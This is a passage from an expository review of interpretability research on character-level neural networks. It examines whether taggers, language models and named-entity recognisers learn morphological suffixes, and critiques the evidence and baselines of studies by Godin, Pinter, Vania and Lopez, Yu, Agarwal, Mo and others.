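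The filter gives −1 for "gu", −0.5 for "us" and −3 for "st", and the network sets all three to 0. It keeps only the filter's highest output in the word, which is the 2 from "ta". The decomposition keeps the two parts of that output, 2.5 from the final "a" and −0.5 from the other letters. If the score for "feminine" gives this filter a weight of 0.8, the final "a" adds 2.0 to that score and the other letters subtract 0.4. The network of Godin and colleagues had 525 filters, from one to six letters wide, and a letter's contribution is its total over all of them.

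The parts always add up to the true score, but how much goes to each is partly a convention. A letter's share also differs from the effect of intervening on that letter. In this example, setting "a" to zero would lower the filter's output by 2, not by the 2.5 assigned to it.

Multiplication is the difficult step in an LSTM, because gates multiply stored values. If the gate and the stored value each have a part from the chosen letters and a part from the others, their product has four terms. Constants aside, Murdoch and colleagues put the term in which both factors come from the chosen letters into β and the other three into γ. Later researchers adapted the method to other networks, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) extended it to transformers, where it can trace contributions from internal components as well as from the input.

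Godin and colleagues checked their version of the decomposition by adding an artificial character to the beginning of Spanish words, with probability p if the word was singular and 1 − p if it was plural. They then trained new convolutional networks to predict number. At p = 1, when the character fully determined the number, the networks labelled every singular test word correctly, and the decomposition always gave the artificial character the largest contribution. As p fell, the word's real ending gained importance. At p = 0.5 the character carried no information about number, and the decomposition attributed the answers to other letters. So the method can find a single decisive character. The check did not cover cases in which several letters matter jointly or count against each other, and some of the paper's more interesting claims are about such cases.

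### "Económicas" and "kronor"

For the main test, Godin and colleagues needed to know which letters a linguist would match to each grammatical feature. Silfverberg and Hulden (2017) had segmented 300 words in each language by hand and, where possible, made these matches. For example, they divided the Spanish adjective *económicas* ("economic") into *económic*, "-a" for feminine and "-s" for plural. This gave 278 word-feature pairs in Finnish, 340 in Spanish and 137 in Swedish.

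In *económicas*, the "a" contributed most to "feminine" and the "s" to "plural", which matches the linguists' analysis. Godin and colleagues tested all the words by comparing the segment linguists had marked with every other stretch of the same length in the word. The marked segment was among the two most influential stretches in 76 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the language and the network. In a harder test, the competing letters did not have to be neighbours, so a two-letter suffix in a six-letter word had 14 alternatives instead of four. The marked segment was then in the top two more than 67 percent of the time in Spanish and Swedish and more than half the time in Finnish.

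The paper gives no chance level for these figures, and that level would vary from word to word. Two random guesses would find a one-letter suffix in the ten letters of *económicas* 20 percent of the time, and a two-letter suffix in the six letters of *kronor* ("crowns", the Swedish currency) 40 percent of the time. A tougher baseline would choose the two stretches nearest the end of the word, since most of these segments are suffixes. That rule finds both segments of *económicas* and the "-or" of *kronor*, but it fails on the Finnish *olivat* ("were"), where the past-tense "i" is the third letter of six. Testing the rule on all the words would show how much of the 76 to 93 percent requires knowing more than that endings matter.

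The two networks also differed on *olivat*. The convolutional network relied most on the "i", as a linguist would, while the LSTM relied most on the "v" that begins the next suffix, "-vat" (third person plural). For *kronor*, the convolutional network relied most on "o" and "r" together. The LSTM relied most on "k" and "r", one letter from the stem and one from the suffix, with "o" and "r" second. Both networks gave the right answer for both words, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that a network used the expected suffix.

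Godin and colleagues then looked at which letters mattered most across all the test words with a given feature. Some of the patterns differ from the linguist's segments but make sense. For Swedish plurals, both networks often relied on "na" or "rna". Swedish forms plurals with "-or", "-ar", "-er" and "-n", and the definite ending "-na" occurs only after one of the first three. This makes "-na" a reliable sign of a plural, although in *krafterna* ("the forces") a linguist would assign the plural to the "-er" before it. For Spanish feminine nouns, the networks relied on "-dad" (*ciudad*, "city") and parts of "-sión" (*precisión*), endings that go with feminine gender but are not feminine suffixes.

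The networks also seem to have used a letter's position. Their input included a special marker at the end of each word. For feminine words, the convolutional network's most frequent two-symbol pattern was "a" followed by that marker (34 percent of words), and the next was "as" (20 percent). Relying on an "a" because it ends the word is closer to recognizing a suffix than relying on an "a" anywhere in the word.

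The title of the paper asks whether such networks discover linguistic rules. The "-na" example suggests that they merely find letter sequences that predict the label. Morphemes are often such sequences, but so are any letters that regularly accompany them. Here too, the networks are not compared with a simple list of endings. The only baseline for their accuracy is the most common value of each feature. The networks were also trained on thousands of examples marked "feminine" or "plural", so their success is not evidence that such categories emerge from predicting text.

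### Why "gusta" isn't feminine

A tagger that relied on a list of endings would mislabel words like *gusta*, a verb that ends in "-a" but has no gender. The Spanish test set contained 243 words that end in "-a" but are not feminine. The convolutional network correctly rejected "feminine" for 199 of them (82 percent), so it must have used something other than the final letter.

In *gusta*, the decomposition gave the stem "gust" a negative contribution to "feminine" that outweighed the final "a". Godin and colleagues concluded that the network generally works this way, with evidence against "feminine" cancelling the evidence from the ending. For each of the 243 words, they found the set of letters with the most positive contribution to "feminine" and the set with the most negative one. They then compared the 199 words the network got right with the 44 it wrongly labelled feminine. The positive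 contributions did not differ (p = 1.000). The negative ones did, but if there were no real difference, one at least this large would still occur about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.070), which misses the usual threshold of 5 percent.

Godin and colleagues call this result borderline but draw a more definite conclusion than it supports. They grouped the words by the network's prediction, so the groups were bound to differ in some way. When the network does not predict "feminine", the score for "feminine" must be lower, or the score for another answer higher, than in the words it got wrong. Their explanation is right only if the difference is in the evidence against "feminine", but the difference might be in the evidence for "no gender", which this test did not measure.

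The paper's appendix adds two comparisons with 219 feminine words ending in "-a". The negative contributions in these words differed from those in the words the network had correctly rejected (p < 0.001) but not detectably from those in the words it had wrongly accepted (p = 0.585), which fits the explanation. However, the positive contributions in the feminine words differed from those in both other groups (p < 0.001), so the evidence for "feminine" was not equally strong in all words ending in "-a". Attaching "-a" to invented stems, some modelled on verbs and some on nouns, would test the role of the stem directly.

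### Hidden units in 24 languages

Finnish, Spanish and Swedish all rely mainly on suffixes. In *Character Eyes*, Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein (2019) compared taggers for 24 languages, 11 of them non-Indo-European, and looked at hidden units instead of letters. Their taggers read each word with 64 forward and 64 backward LSTM units, passed the units' final values to a second network that read the whole sentence, and predicted the word's part of speech.

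For each unit, they took its average absolute value over the letters of a word, sorted these averages into 16 bins, and measured how much the bin reveals about the part of speech:

I = Σ P(t, b) ln [ P(t, b) / (P(t) P(b)) ],

summed over all parts of speech t and bins b. The result, called mutual information, is 0 for a unit that behaves the same way on nouns, verbs and everything else. The total over all 128 units is the language's "mass".

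The authors expected high totals for agglutinative languages, which build words by chaining separate suffixes or prefixes, each with one function. They expected low totals for Arabic and Hebrew, where vowels and consonants of different morphemes interleave. Four of the five agglutinative languages were among the top six, and Arabic and Hebrew were near the bottom. The table gives examples, with the taggers' accuracy on new text.

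| Language | Word structure | Mass | Tagging accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | agglutinative | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Coptic | agglutinative | 58.1 | 92.5 |
| Turkish | agglutinative | 30.1 | 92.5 |
| Basque | agglutinative | 20.6 | 92.4 |
| English | several functions per ending | 16.0 | 93.3 |
| Arabic | interleaved | 12.6 | 95.9 |
| Hebrew | interleaved | 11.4 | 94.6 |

In these examples, accuracy is highest where the mass is low, so a high mass does not mean that a tagger handles a language well. In slides for the paper, Pinter and colleagues asked whether they were measuring datasets instead of languages. There is good reason to suspect this, because mutual information calculated from few words is too high on average, by roughly (B − 1)(T − 1) / 2N for B bins, T parts of speech and N words. Pinter and colleagues used 11 parts of speech and only words that occurred often in the training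 data. If a language had 200 such words, spread over all the bins, the error would be about 0.375 per unit, or 48 for 128 units. With 2,000 words, the total would be about 5. The paper does not list the number of words per language, so a small dataset could account for much of a mass like Tamil's.

The direction in which the informative units read also seemed to depend on whether the language favours prefixes or suffixes. In English, which favours suffixes, 80 percent of the most informative units read backwards. In Coptic, the only language in the sample that favours prefixes, 71 percent read forwards. A unit tends to respond when it reaches the affix and then stay active, so its average activation over the word is high if it reaches the affix early.

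If those units were the important ones, English should do better with more backward units. Pinter and colleagues tested this by training new taggers with a different balance of forward and backward units, rather than by removing units from a trained network. English scored 93.86 percent with only forward units and 93.87 percent with only backward units, against 93.65 percent with 64 of each. Even Coptic did slightly better with only forward units (93.10 percent) than with only backward ones (92.91 percent). Using only forward units raised accuracy by 0.25 points across all languages and by 0.59 points in agglutinative languages.

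A likely reason for the mismatch is that the second network receives only each unit's final value, whereas the measure averages over the whole word. A forward unit reads the suffix last, just before it passes its final value to the second network.

The improvement could also come from having more connections. A group of 128 units that all read in one direction has 128² = 16,384 connections among its units, while two separate groups of 64 have 8,192 in total. Pinter and colleagues call this a major caveat in their slides.

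### Can letters replace morphological annotation?

If networks find useful endings on their own, linguistic annotation may be unnecessary. In *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2016) wrote that earlier models that both read and predicted characters "obviate the need for morphological tagging", meaning that nobody has to tag the text before training. Their own model read words letter by letter through a convolutional network but predicted whole words.

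They measured its predictions by perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On a million words of Czech, the larger version of their model reached 371, against 493 for a model that read whole words and 398 for one that also received morphemes. In Russian the figures were 261, 357 and 271. In Arabic, letters and morphemes tied at 148. The morphemes came from an automatic segmentation program, so the comparison shows that letters were at least as useful as that program's output, but it doesn't test them against correct morphology.

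Kim and colleagues expected each filter to respond to a different morpheme, but the letter sequences their filters picked out were generally not valid morphemes. The network's internal representations did separate prefixes from suffixes. However, Kim and colleagues defined a prefix as any sequence that includes the start-of-word marker and a suffix as any that includes the end-of-word marker, so the markers alone could produce this separation.

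Vania and Lopez (2017), in *From Characters to Words to in Between*, made the comparison with correct morphology. They trained language models on ten languages, varying only how they represented the input words. For Czech and Russian, they could also supply human annotation of each word's dictionary form and grammatical features. The perplexities in the table are much lower than those of Kim and colleagues because these models predicted only the 5,000 most frequent words and a symbol for all others.

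| How the model read each word | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| As a whole | 41.46 | 34.93 |
| Letter by letter | 34.25 | 28.44 |
| As overlapping three-letter sequences | 33.59 | 27.72 |
| As human annotation | 30.07 | 26.44 |

Annotation lowered perplexity by a further 10 percent in Czech and 5 percent in Russian compared with the best model that used spelling. The gain was largest for words that follow a Czech noun, where perplexity fell from 50.34 to 40.86. The two papers do not contradict each other, because models that used letters did better than models that used automatic segments, and models that used human annotation did better still.

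Vania and Lopez also tested whether more text would let the models that used spelling match the annotated one. With ten times as much Czech, those models still did worse than the annotated one. They also did worse than they had with a million words (35.82 against 32.34 for three-letter sequences), which suggests a problem with the test. Vania and Lopez kept the smaller dataset's list of words to predict, and they acknowledge that this disadvantaged the models trained on more text.

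The advantage of annotation may also exaggerate how much morphology the networks failed to learn. The Czech noun *hrad* ("castle") has the same form as a subject and as an object. The letters alone don't show which it is, but a human annotator reads the whole sentence and records it, so the annotation can contain information from words that the model has yet to predict. When Vania and Lopez used an automatic analyser for Arabic, perplexity was 42.85, worse than the 39.87 they got from three-letter sequences.

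The models learned mostly about affixes from spelling. The words closest to "man" were "mayr", "many", "mary" and "may" in the model that read letter by letter, and "person", "anyone", "children" and "men" in the whole-word model. Vania and Lopez concluded that representing words by their spelling captures similarities between affixes but loses the meaning of roots.

### Chains, interleaved roots and copies

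In English, it is easy to mistake a familiar ending for a morpheme because a word usually has only one or two suffixes. The difference between endings and morphemes is clearer in other ways of building words.

Agglutinative languages build words from long chains of morphemes. The Turkish *evlerinizden* ("from your houses") consists of *ev* ("house") and suffixes for plural, "your" and "from". Each suffix has one function, which should help a network. But a noun has so many possible forms that most are rare, so a network can't rely on memorising them. It also has to find boundaries in the middle of the word and treat different spellings as the same suffix. The plural is "-ler" in *evler* but "-lar" in *kitaplar* ("books"), because its vowel adapts to the stem. In Vania and Lopez's experiments, models that used spelling had lower perplexity than models that used whole words, and the reduction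 was larger in Turkish (25 percent) and Finnish (23 percent) than in any of the other eight languages. Spelling is therefore useful in these two languages, though a model could gain a good deal from recognising the last suffix alone.

In root-and-pattern morphology, a morpheme need not be a continuous string. The Arabic root *k-t-b* has to do with writing, and appears in *katab* ("wrote") and *takaatab* ("wrote to each other") with vowels between its consonants. There is no position where the root ends and the pattern begins, so a probe for boundaries would not work, and neither would the main test of Godin and colleagues, which compares continuous stretches of letters. Their harder version allows any set of letters, so it could be applied to Arabic to show whether a tagger relies on *k*, *t* and *b* together.

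Ordinary Arabic spelling removes much of this difficulty because it leaves out short vowels. *Maktab* ("office") is written *mktb*, which puts the three root consonants next to each other. Vania and Lopez think this is why three-letter sequences did so well in Arabic and Hebrew, where they gave perplexities 17 and 20 percent lower than whole words did. Their results are therefore weak evidence that networks can handle interleaved morphemes, and text with all its vowels written out would be a better test.

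Reduplication forms a word by copying. The Indonesian *anak* means "child" and *anak-anak* "children". No fixed sequence of letters marks the plural, since the second half is a copy of the first. A network therefore can't rely on a list of endings and has to store the first half and compare it with the second. Vania and Lopez measured how well their models predicted the word after a reduplicated one. Perplexity was 99.2 for the model that read letters, 101.7 for whole words and 117.2 for subword tokens. The advantage of letters over whole words came almost entirely from rare words, where perplexity was 137.4 for letters and 157.0 for whole words.

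The subword model did badly partly because its tokens rarely matched the structure of reduplicated words, only 6 of 252 of which were split correctly. But Indonesian spelling normally puts a hyphen between the two copies, so the model that read letters could have recognised reduplication from the hyphen without comparing the halves. Testing it on pairs such as *anak-anak* and an invented *anak-buah*, which joins two different nouns, would show whether it compares them. Reduplicated forms also made up only 2.6 percent of the Indonesian text, so the models had little to gain from learning the pattern.

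Recent work on such languages has mostly compared ways of dividing text into tokens. In *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, Altinok (2026) trained Turkish transformers with vocabularies from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The smallest vocabulary split words into six or seven pieces on average, close to single letters. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, models with this vocabulary scored between 74 and 80 percent, depending on the text used to build it, against 82 to 83 percent with 52,000 tokens. But Altinok trained every model on sequences of 128 tokens, which is about 20 words with the smallest vocabulary and over 90 with the 52,000-token one. The lower scores may therefore reflect the shorter context rather than the models learning less about Turkish morphology. Toraman and colleagues (2023) found character input generally worse for Turkish, while Altinok reports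 that it can be competitive on some tasks.

In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) tested seven large language models on producing Arabic words from roots and patterns, and measured how closely each model's tokens matched a linguist's segmentation. A close match was neither necessary nor sufficient for producing the right forms, so a model can apparently learn interleaved morphology from tokens that don't line up with the morphemes. These models had subword vocabularies. Testing a character-level model on invented three-consonant roots, in fully vowelled text, would show whether it can learn the same patterns from letters alone.

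## Recognising names the model has never seen

A named entity recogniser finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text. New names appear all the time, so a recogniser that only remembered the names in its training data would miss many of them. A word's spelling can help show whether it is a name. Yu, Mayhew and colleagues (2018), in *On the Strength of Character Language Models for Multilingual Named Entity Recognition*, give the examples "hoekstenberger" and "abstractually". Neither word exists, but a reader will take the first for a name and the second for an ordinary word, even in lower case and without context. "Hoekst" recalls the Dutch surname Hoekstra, and many German surnames end in "-berger". "Abstractually" joins "abstract" to the ending of "actually" and "usually".

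A character-level model that makes the same distinction may have learned "-berger" as a suffix of names, or only that certain letters often follow each other in names.

### One model for names and one for other words

Yu and colleagues trained one character-level model on a list of words from names and another on a list of other words. Both models read each word without the sentence around it. To classify a new word, they chose the label of the model that gave it the lower perplexity. They also labelled a word as not a name if its perplexity under the name model was above a fixed threshold, or if it had only one letter.

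Their best models were six-gram models, which predict each character from the five before it. Comparing the two perplexities amounts to checking the sign of a sum:

S = Σ log₂ [ p_name(cᵢ | previous five) / p_other(cᵢ | previous five) ],

where i runs over the letters of the word and a marker for its end. If S is positive, the word gets the label "name". Perplexity averages the same log probabilities over the same number of symbols, so the two comparisons always agree.

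Take the invented surname "drelkov", which has the familiar ending of "Romanov". The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Next character | Name model | Other-word model | log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| r | 0.08 | 0.16 | −1 |
| e | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| l | 0.04 | 0.02 | +1 |
| k | 0.04 | 0.01 | +2 |
| o | 0.16 | 0.04 | +2 |
| v | 0.32 | 0.02 | +4 |
| end of word | 0.64 | 0.04 | +4 |

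The sum is 12 bits, so the name model gives "drelkov" a probability 2¹² = 4,096 times as high as the other model does. The perplexities are about 8 for the name model and 23 for the other. The letters "ov" and the end of the word contribute 10 of the 12 bits, mainly because ordinary English words almost never end in "v".

A six-gram model can recognise a name it has never seen because it falls back on shorter sequences. If "relko" never occurred in training, the model looks up "elko" and then "lko", which it may have counted in "Volkov". It also reserves some probability for characters that have never followed a given sequence. Witten–Bell discounting, the method Yu and colleagues used, reserves T / (N + T) for a sequence that occurred N times, followed by T different characters. If "lko" occurred 30 times, followed by two different characters, the model would reserve 2/32, or about 6 percent.

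Comparing the perplexities treats names and other words as equally common, but only about 16 percent of the words in the English test data belonged to names. By Bayes' rule, a word would therefore need an S above 2.4 bits to be more likely a name than not. The threshold on the name model's perplexity may partly correct for this.

### Capitals and remembered names

On English news, the six-gram models scored an F1 of 92.8 at deciding whether each word was part of a name. Tagging every word that had occurred in a name in the training data scored 43.4, and tagging every capitalised word scored 79.5. A full recogniser from *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016), which also uses the surrounding sentence, scored 96.4.

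The neural models did worse. The best in the published comparison, a log-bilinear model, scored 82.8. It predicts a character from a weighted sum of the number lists for earlier characters. Two simpler neural models scored 76.0 and 73.7, both below the capitalisation rule. Yu and colleagues also tried a recurrent network and called its results "underwhelming". They suggest the neural models had too little training data.

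The score of 92.8 is therefore not evidence that a neural network formed a suffix unit. A six-gram model stores counts for "kov", "ov" and many other overlapping strings, and none of them is marked as a suffix. Its success shows that English names are spelled differently from other words in ways that simple counting can detect.

Capitals account for some of the success. The models read "Obama" with its capital "O", and Yu and colleagues report no test on lower-case English. If 96 percent of words in names and 6 percent of other words began with a capital, the capital alone would add log₂ 16 = 4 bits to S, as much as the "v" in "drelkov". Five of the eight languages in the study use scripts without capitals, so their scores are better evidence of how well the models recognise names without them.

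| Language | Words from names in training | Log-bilinear model | Six-gram models | Lample and colleagues' recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 54.4 | 64.5 | 69.9 | 84.4 |
| Arabic | 29.3 | 46.1 | 54.7 | 69.8 |
| Bengali | 47.7 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 87.6 |
| Farsi | 30.5 | 50.4 | 60.8 | 76.4 |
| Hindi | 30.9 | 54.8 | 63.8 | 86.3 |

In the languages without capitals, the six-gram models still beat exact matching by 15 to 33 points, so letter patterns other than capitals clearly help. But the models were much further behind the full recogniser than in English. In the two other languages with capitals, they scored 84.1 (Somali) and 80.5 (Tagalog), while the capitalisation rule scored 69.5 and 77.6.

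All these scores include names that the models had seen in training. The exact-match score of 43.4 understates how well memory alone can do, because that rule also tags ordinary words that occur in some name, such as "bank". Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, used a table that gives each word its most frequent label in training, and scored 77.4 on the same collection of news.

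They also found that about 65 percent of the name words in the test set occurred in the standard training set. Even with perfect precision, an F1 of 92.8 requires finding at least 86.6 percent of the name words (0.928 / (2 − 0.928)), so the six-gram models must have recognised many names outside that training set. Those names were not necessarily new to the models, because Yu and colleagues trained their English models on names from Wikipedia, which may include most of the names missing from the standard training set.

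### Names outside the training data

Yu and colleagues report results on unseen names only for a recogniser that combined the spelling models with other information. They took CogCompNER, an existing recogniser with hand-designed features, and added a feature indicating which of the two spelling models had the lower perplexity. In English they also added features for words that resembled Arabic or Russian names. The table gives F1 on names that did not occur in the recogniser's training data. A name counted as correct only if the recogniser found all of it and gave it the right type.

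| Language | Without spelling models | With spelling models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4 | 85.2 | +0.8 |
| Amharic | 42.7 | 48.4 | +5.7 |
| Arabic | 25.0 | 32.0 | +7.0 |
| Bengali | 51.9 | 54.0 | +2.1 |
| Hindi | 53.9 | 55.4 | +1.5 |
| Somali | 67.2 | 68.0 | +0.8 |
| Tagalog | 68.3 | 65.2 | −3.1 |

Farsi did not improve. The two largest gains were in languages without capitals, where the recogniser had less to go on.

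Yu and colleagues do not explain the loss in Tagalog. One possible reason is that the spelling models added little there beyond what capitals already revealed, since they beat the capitalisation rule by only 2.9 points. The training data may also have contributed, because for every language except English, the spelling models learned from the same annotated text as the recogniser. Unless the researchers set some of that text aside, the feature was more reliable during training than on new text, and the recogniser would have learned to rely on it too heavily. This would affect all seven languages, but would be most likely to cause a net loss where the feature added little.

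Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, measured more directly how much recognisers depend on the form of names. They used BERT, a transformer that reads subword tokens, in a version that ignores capitals. They replaced each name in the training and test text with random words, using the same words each time the name appeared. "Putin", for example, always became "the united". The recogniser could still memorise the replacements it saw in training, but those it had not seen no longer looked like names.

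Recall fell from 89.1 to 76.3 percent on names that occurred in training and from 79.1 to 46.7 percent on unseen names, so the form of a name matters far more when the recogniser has not memorised it. When the researchers gave every occurrence a different random replacement, recall on unseen names rose to 54.0 percent, probably because the recogniser could no longer rely on memorised names and learned more from the context.

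This rules out capitals as the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of suffixes. Random words also remove the pattern of a first name followed by a surname, and whole words such as "Street" at the end of a place name. They may also cause the recogniser to make errors, since "the united" looks like ordinary text.

In *MINER*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2022) compared two milder changes. A recogniser based on BERT had an F1 of 81.8 when names in the test set contained typing errors, but only 64.4 when the names were replaced with other unfamiliar ones. A misspelled name keeps most of its letters, often including its ending, which may be why the recogniser did better with typing errors. But the comparison was uneven, because 71 percent of the names in the first test were absent from training, compared with 96 percent in the second. They then trained the recogniser on pairs of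 sentences that differed only in the name, rewarding it for representing what the two had in common. This raised the scores to 87.1 and 78.0.

Large language models still have more trouble with unseen names in some settings. In *Padārtha* (2026), a test of name recognition in classical Sanskrit, every model found seen names far more often than unseen ones. Gemini did best on the unseen names, finding between 55.6 and 67.2 percent of them.

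In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), by contrast, Gemini 3.0 Flash classified people by race or ethnicity equally well whether or not their surname was on the 2010 US Census list. The study presents this as evidence that the model generalises from the form of a name. That is plausible, but a surname missing from the list may still have appeared in the model's training text, and accuracy alone does not show which part of the name mattered.

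### The last state of a character LSTM

Lample and colleagues' recogniser contains a character-level network, a bidirectional LSTM with 25 hidden units in each direction, that could in principle learn suffixes. The recogniser joins the network's final forward and backward states into a list of 50 numbers and adds a second list from a lookup table that represents the whole word. A larger LSTM processes these combined lists for the entire sentence. All words missing from the table share one entry, so only the 50 numbers from the character-level network distinguish "Drelkov" from other unknown words.

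The authors chose LSTMs because their states tend to reflect the most recent input. They expected the forward LSTM's final state to represent the suffix and the backward LSTM's to represent the prefix. The same letters can function differently at the end of a word than at its start, so they preferred LSTMs to a convolutional network, which is designed to find a pattern wherever it occurs.

Lample and colleagues gave this as a reason for the design, not as a finding. They did not train a probe on the final states, alter those states, or calculate attributions to letters. Such attributions could show whether "ov" contributed more than the rest of "Drelkov". They did remove the character LSTMs and retrain the recogniser.

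| Language | Without character LSTMs | With character LSTMs | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.20 | 90.94 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 83.44 | 85.75 | 2.31 |
| German | 75.06 | 78.76 | 3.70 |
| Dutch | 73.14 | 81.74 | 8.60 |

The character LSTMs clearly helped, but removing them takes away every spelling clue at once, including capitals, hyphens, stems and endings. The German result makes capitals a less likely explanation, because German capitalises all nouns. Even in German, the gain could come from recognising the parts of compounds or relating inflected forms of a known name, rather than from recognising suffixes typical of names.

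Researchers still make similar claims without testing them directly. In the 2026 study of Turkish, Altinok also reports an F1 of 0.70 for a character-level recogniser and attributes it to patterns of affixes and character shape. Memorised names or clues from neighbouring words could also explain the score.

### The name or the sentence around it

In "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917", a reader has several reasons to think "Romanov" refers to a person. The word follows a common first name, is capitalised and ends in "-ov", and only a person can abdicate. McDonald's 1993 paper, *Internal and External Evidence in the Identification and Semantic Categorization of Proper Names*, calls evidence within a name internal and evidence from the surrounding text external. Agarwal and colleagues, who give the Romanov example, measured how much recognisers rely on each kind of evidence.

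They trained all their recognisers on news and tested them on other news and on Wikipedia. Some received only the word to be labelled, and others only the rest of the sentence. The table gives F1 for deciding whether a word belongs to a name and, after the slash, for also getting the type of name right.

| System | What it received | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of training labels | word | 77.4 / 67.7 | 56.1 / 39.8 |
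| Classifier on word vectors | word | 90.2 / 77.2 | 81.6 / 53.4 |
| LSTM | context | 66.5 / 59.8 | 38.2 / 30.2 |
| LSTM | both | 96.5 / 91.0 | 82.8 / 63.6 |
| BERT | word | 95.1 / 80.3 | 87.6 / 58.0 |
| BERT | context | 60.1 / 51.6 | 62.7 / 52.2 |
| BERT | both | 97.7 / 92.5 | 88.1 / 75.2 |

The word alone is nearly enough to decide whether something is a name. On Wikipedia, BERT scored 87.6 without the surrounding sentence and 88.1 with it. Context helps more in identifying the type of name, where it added 17 points, as one would expect for a word like "Washington", which can be a person or a place.

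The scores for context alone probably understate what BERT can learn from a sentence. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the word with a placeholder only during testing, so BERT had not been trained to handle it. On Wikipedia, BERT found 91.5 percent of the name words, but fewer than half of its name labels were correct. The value of context also depends on the texts. About a third of the organisations in the news test set appeared in sentences with sports scores, such as "France 0 Italy 1", while in another collection 35 percent of people's names followed a title such as "Mr."

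Agarwal and colleagues gave an LSTM one gate for the word and one for its context, to see which it relied on. For words in names, the context gate averaged 0.91 whether the answer was right or wrong, while the word gate averaged 0.83 for right answers and 0.65 for wrong ones. They concluded that recognisers rely too much on the word itself. But an unfamiliar name could both lower the word gate and make an error more likely, so the averages are weak evidence for this conclusion, and the comparison of separate systems is more convincing.

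Part of the reliance on words may be sensible. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 sentences in which the context-only LSTM had made a mistake, hid the word, and asked people to identify its type. People were right in only 23.5 percent of the sentences. In most of the others they agreed on a wrong answer, so the sentence was misleading without the word.

But recognisers also rely on the name even when the sentence contradicts it. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) swapped names between types, for example putting a place name where a person's name belonged. A large version of BERT scored only 25.5, and training designed to make it use context raised the score to 38.6.

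The classifier in the second row of the table had a separate list of numbers for every word, learned from a vast amount of text. It could therefore use "the word itself" to recognise "Romanov" without access to its letters, including those in its ending. Agarwal and colleagues expected character-level models to give similar results but did not test any. They suggest that BERT's advantage may come from learning more about the parts of words, but leave that question to later work.

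### Swapping the endings

An experimenter could isolate the effect of the ending by swapping endings between invented words. Yu and colleagues' examples would become "hoekstenually" and "abstractberger". A recogniser that relies on endings should label "abstractberger" as a name and "hoekstenually" as an ordinary word. This pair is still badly matched, because "-ually" forms adverbs, which fit into different sentences from names.

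The endings "-sson", as in "Eriksson", and "-tion" would be better. They have the same length and the same last two letters, and both "They discussed dorlasson" and "They discussed dorlation" are possible sentences. The experimenter would attach both endings to many invented stems, keep the sentence the same, and give both members of a pair a capital or neither. The effect of the ending would be the average of

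P(name | stem + sson) − P(name | stem + tion).

A positive effect would show that the ending matters when capitals and context can't help. But a six-gram model would pass the same test, so the effect alone wouldn't show that the network has a suffix unit.

The next step would be to intervene on the hidden state. Replacing the whole state after "dorlation" with the state after "dorlasson" would prove nothing in an LSTM, since everything the network retains about the word is in that state and the answer would have to change. The experimenter could instead calculate the average difference between the two endings over many stems,

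d = average of [ h(stem + sson) − h(stem + tion) ],

and add d to the state after a new word in "-tion". If the network treats "-sson" as a unit that can combine with any stem, the new word should become more likely to get the label "person". A direction calculated from "-ville" should make "place" more likely instead. Random directions of the same length should do neither, and nor should directions from pairs such as "-tion" and "-ment", which differ in spelling but not in whether they suggest a name.

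*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a similar design to study the choice between "a" and "an". It inserted an invented token into three language models and changed the token's representation only along a direction associated with its sound. This strongly shifted the choice of article in all three models.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run such a test on the names of people or places in a character-level network. The closest description of a name-suffix unit is in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), which examined a language model made up of many smaller networks called experts, only some of which process any given token. It labels one early-layer expert "common word suffixes in proper nouns, particularly surnames and location names". The label describes the input on which the expert is active but, as with the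 word unit of Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, doesn't establish what the model uses the expert for.

In the closest experiment, reported in *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models infer what a drug does from the ending of its name. They combined invented stems with real endings, as in "dimicillin", and with invented endings of the same length, as in "dimiglimto". They then asked ten models what each drug was, offering the definition that fits the real ending, two unrelated definitions and the answer "non-existent drug". The models chose the definition that fits the real ending more often when the name had that ending than when it had an invented one.

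For 653 real drugs, Mo and colleagues also replaced the stem, the ending or both. Writing R for a real part and N for an invented one, with the stem first, they measured the contribution of the ending as

affix score = (p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN),

where p is the probability of the right definition. Suppose it is 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 with an invented stem, 0.2 with an invented ending and 0.1 with both. The affix score is then 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The stem alone accounts for 0.125 and the combination of the two for the remaining 0.125.

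In one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, 384 of the 653 drugs had no reliable signal. Of the other 269, the ending was the main contributor for 120 and the full name for 115. The stem alone was rarely the main contributor. The ending tended to matter more for drugs rarer in the training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.21). A recogniser of people's names might show the same pattern, relying on memory for common names and on endings for rare ones.

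Mo and colleagues then ran the model on "dimiglimto" and copied in hidden states from its run on "dimicillin", one layer and position at a time. Copying the state at the last token of the name, in the early to middle layers, made the definition of a "-cillin" drug much more likely. Copying states from names with a real stem and an invented ending had a much weaker effect. The models therefore used information from the ending, which none of the experiments on names of people and places has shown.

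Mo and colleagues also found a single direction that controlled the answer. Moving the hidden state along it in layer 8 changed 84 percent of confident choices of the definition to "non-existent drug", and 76 percent of confident rejections to the definition. Random directions had almost no effect. But they had found this direction by comparing names the model accepted as drugs with names it rejected, all with the same real ending. The direction may therefore represent whether the model accepts the name, and not the suffix "-cillin".

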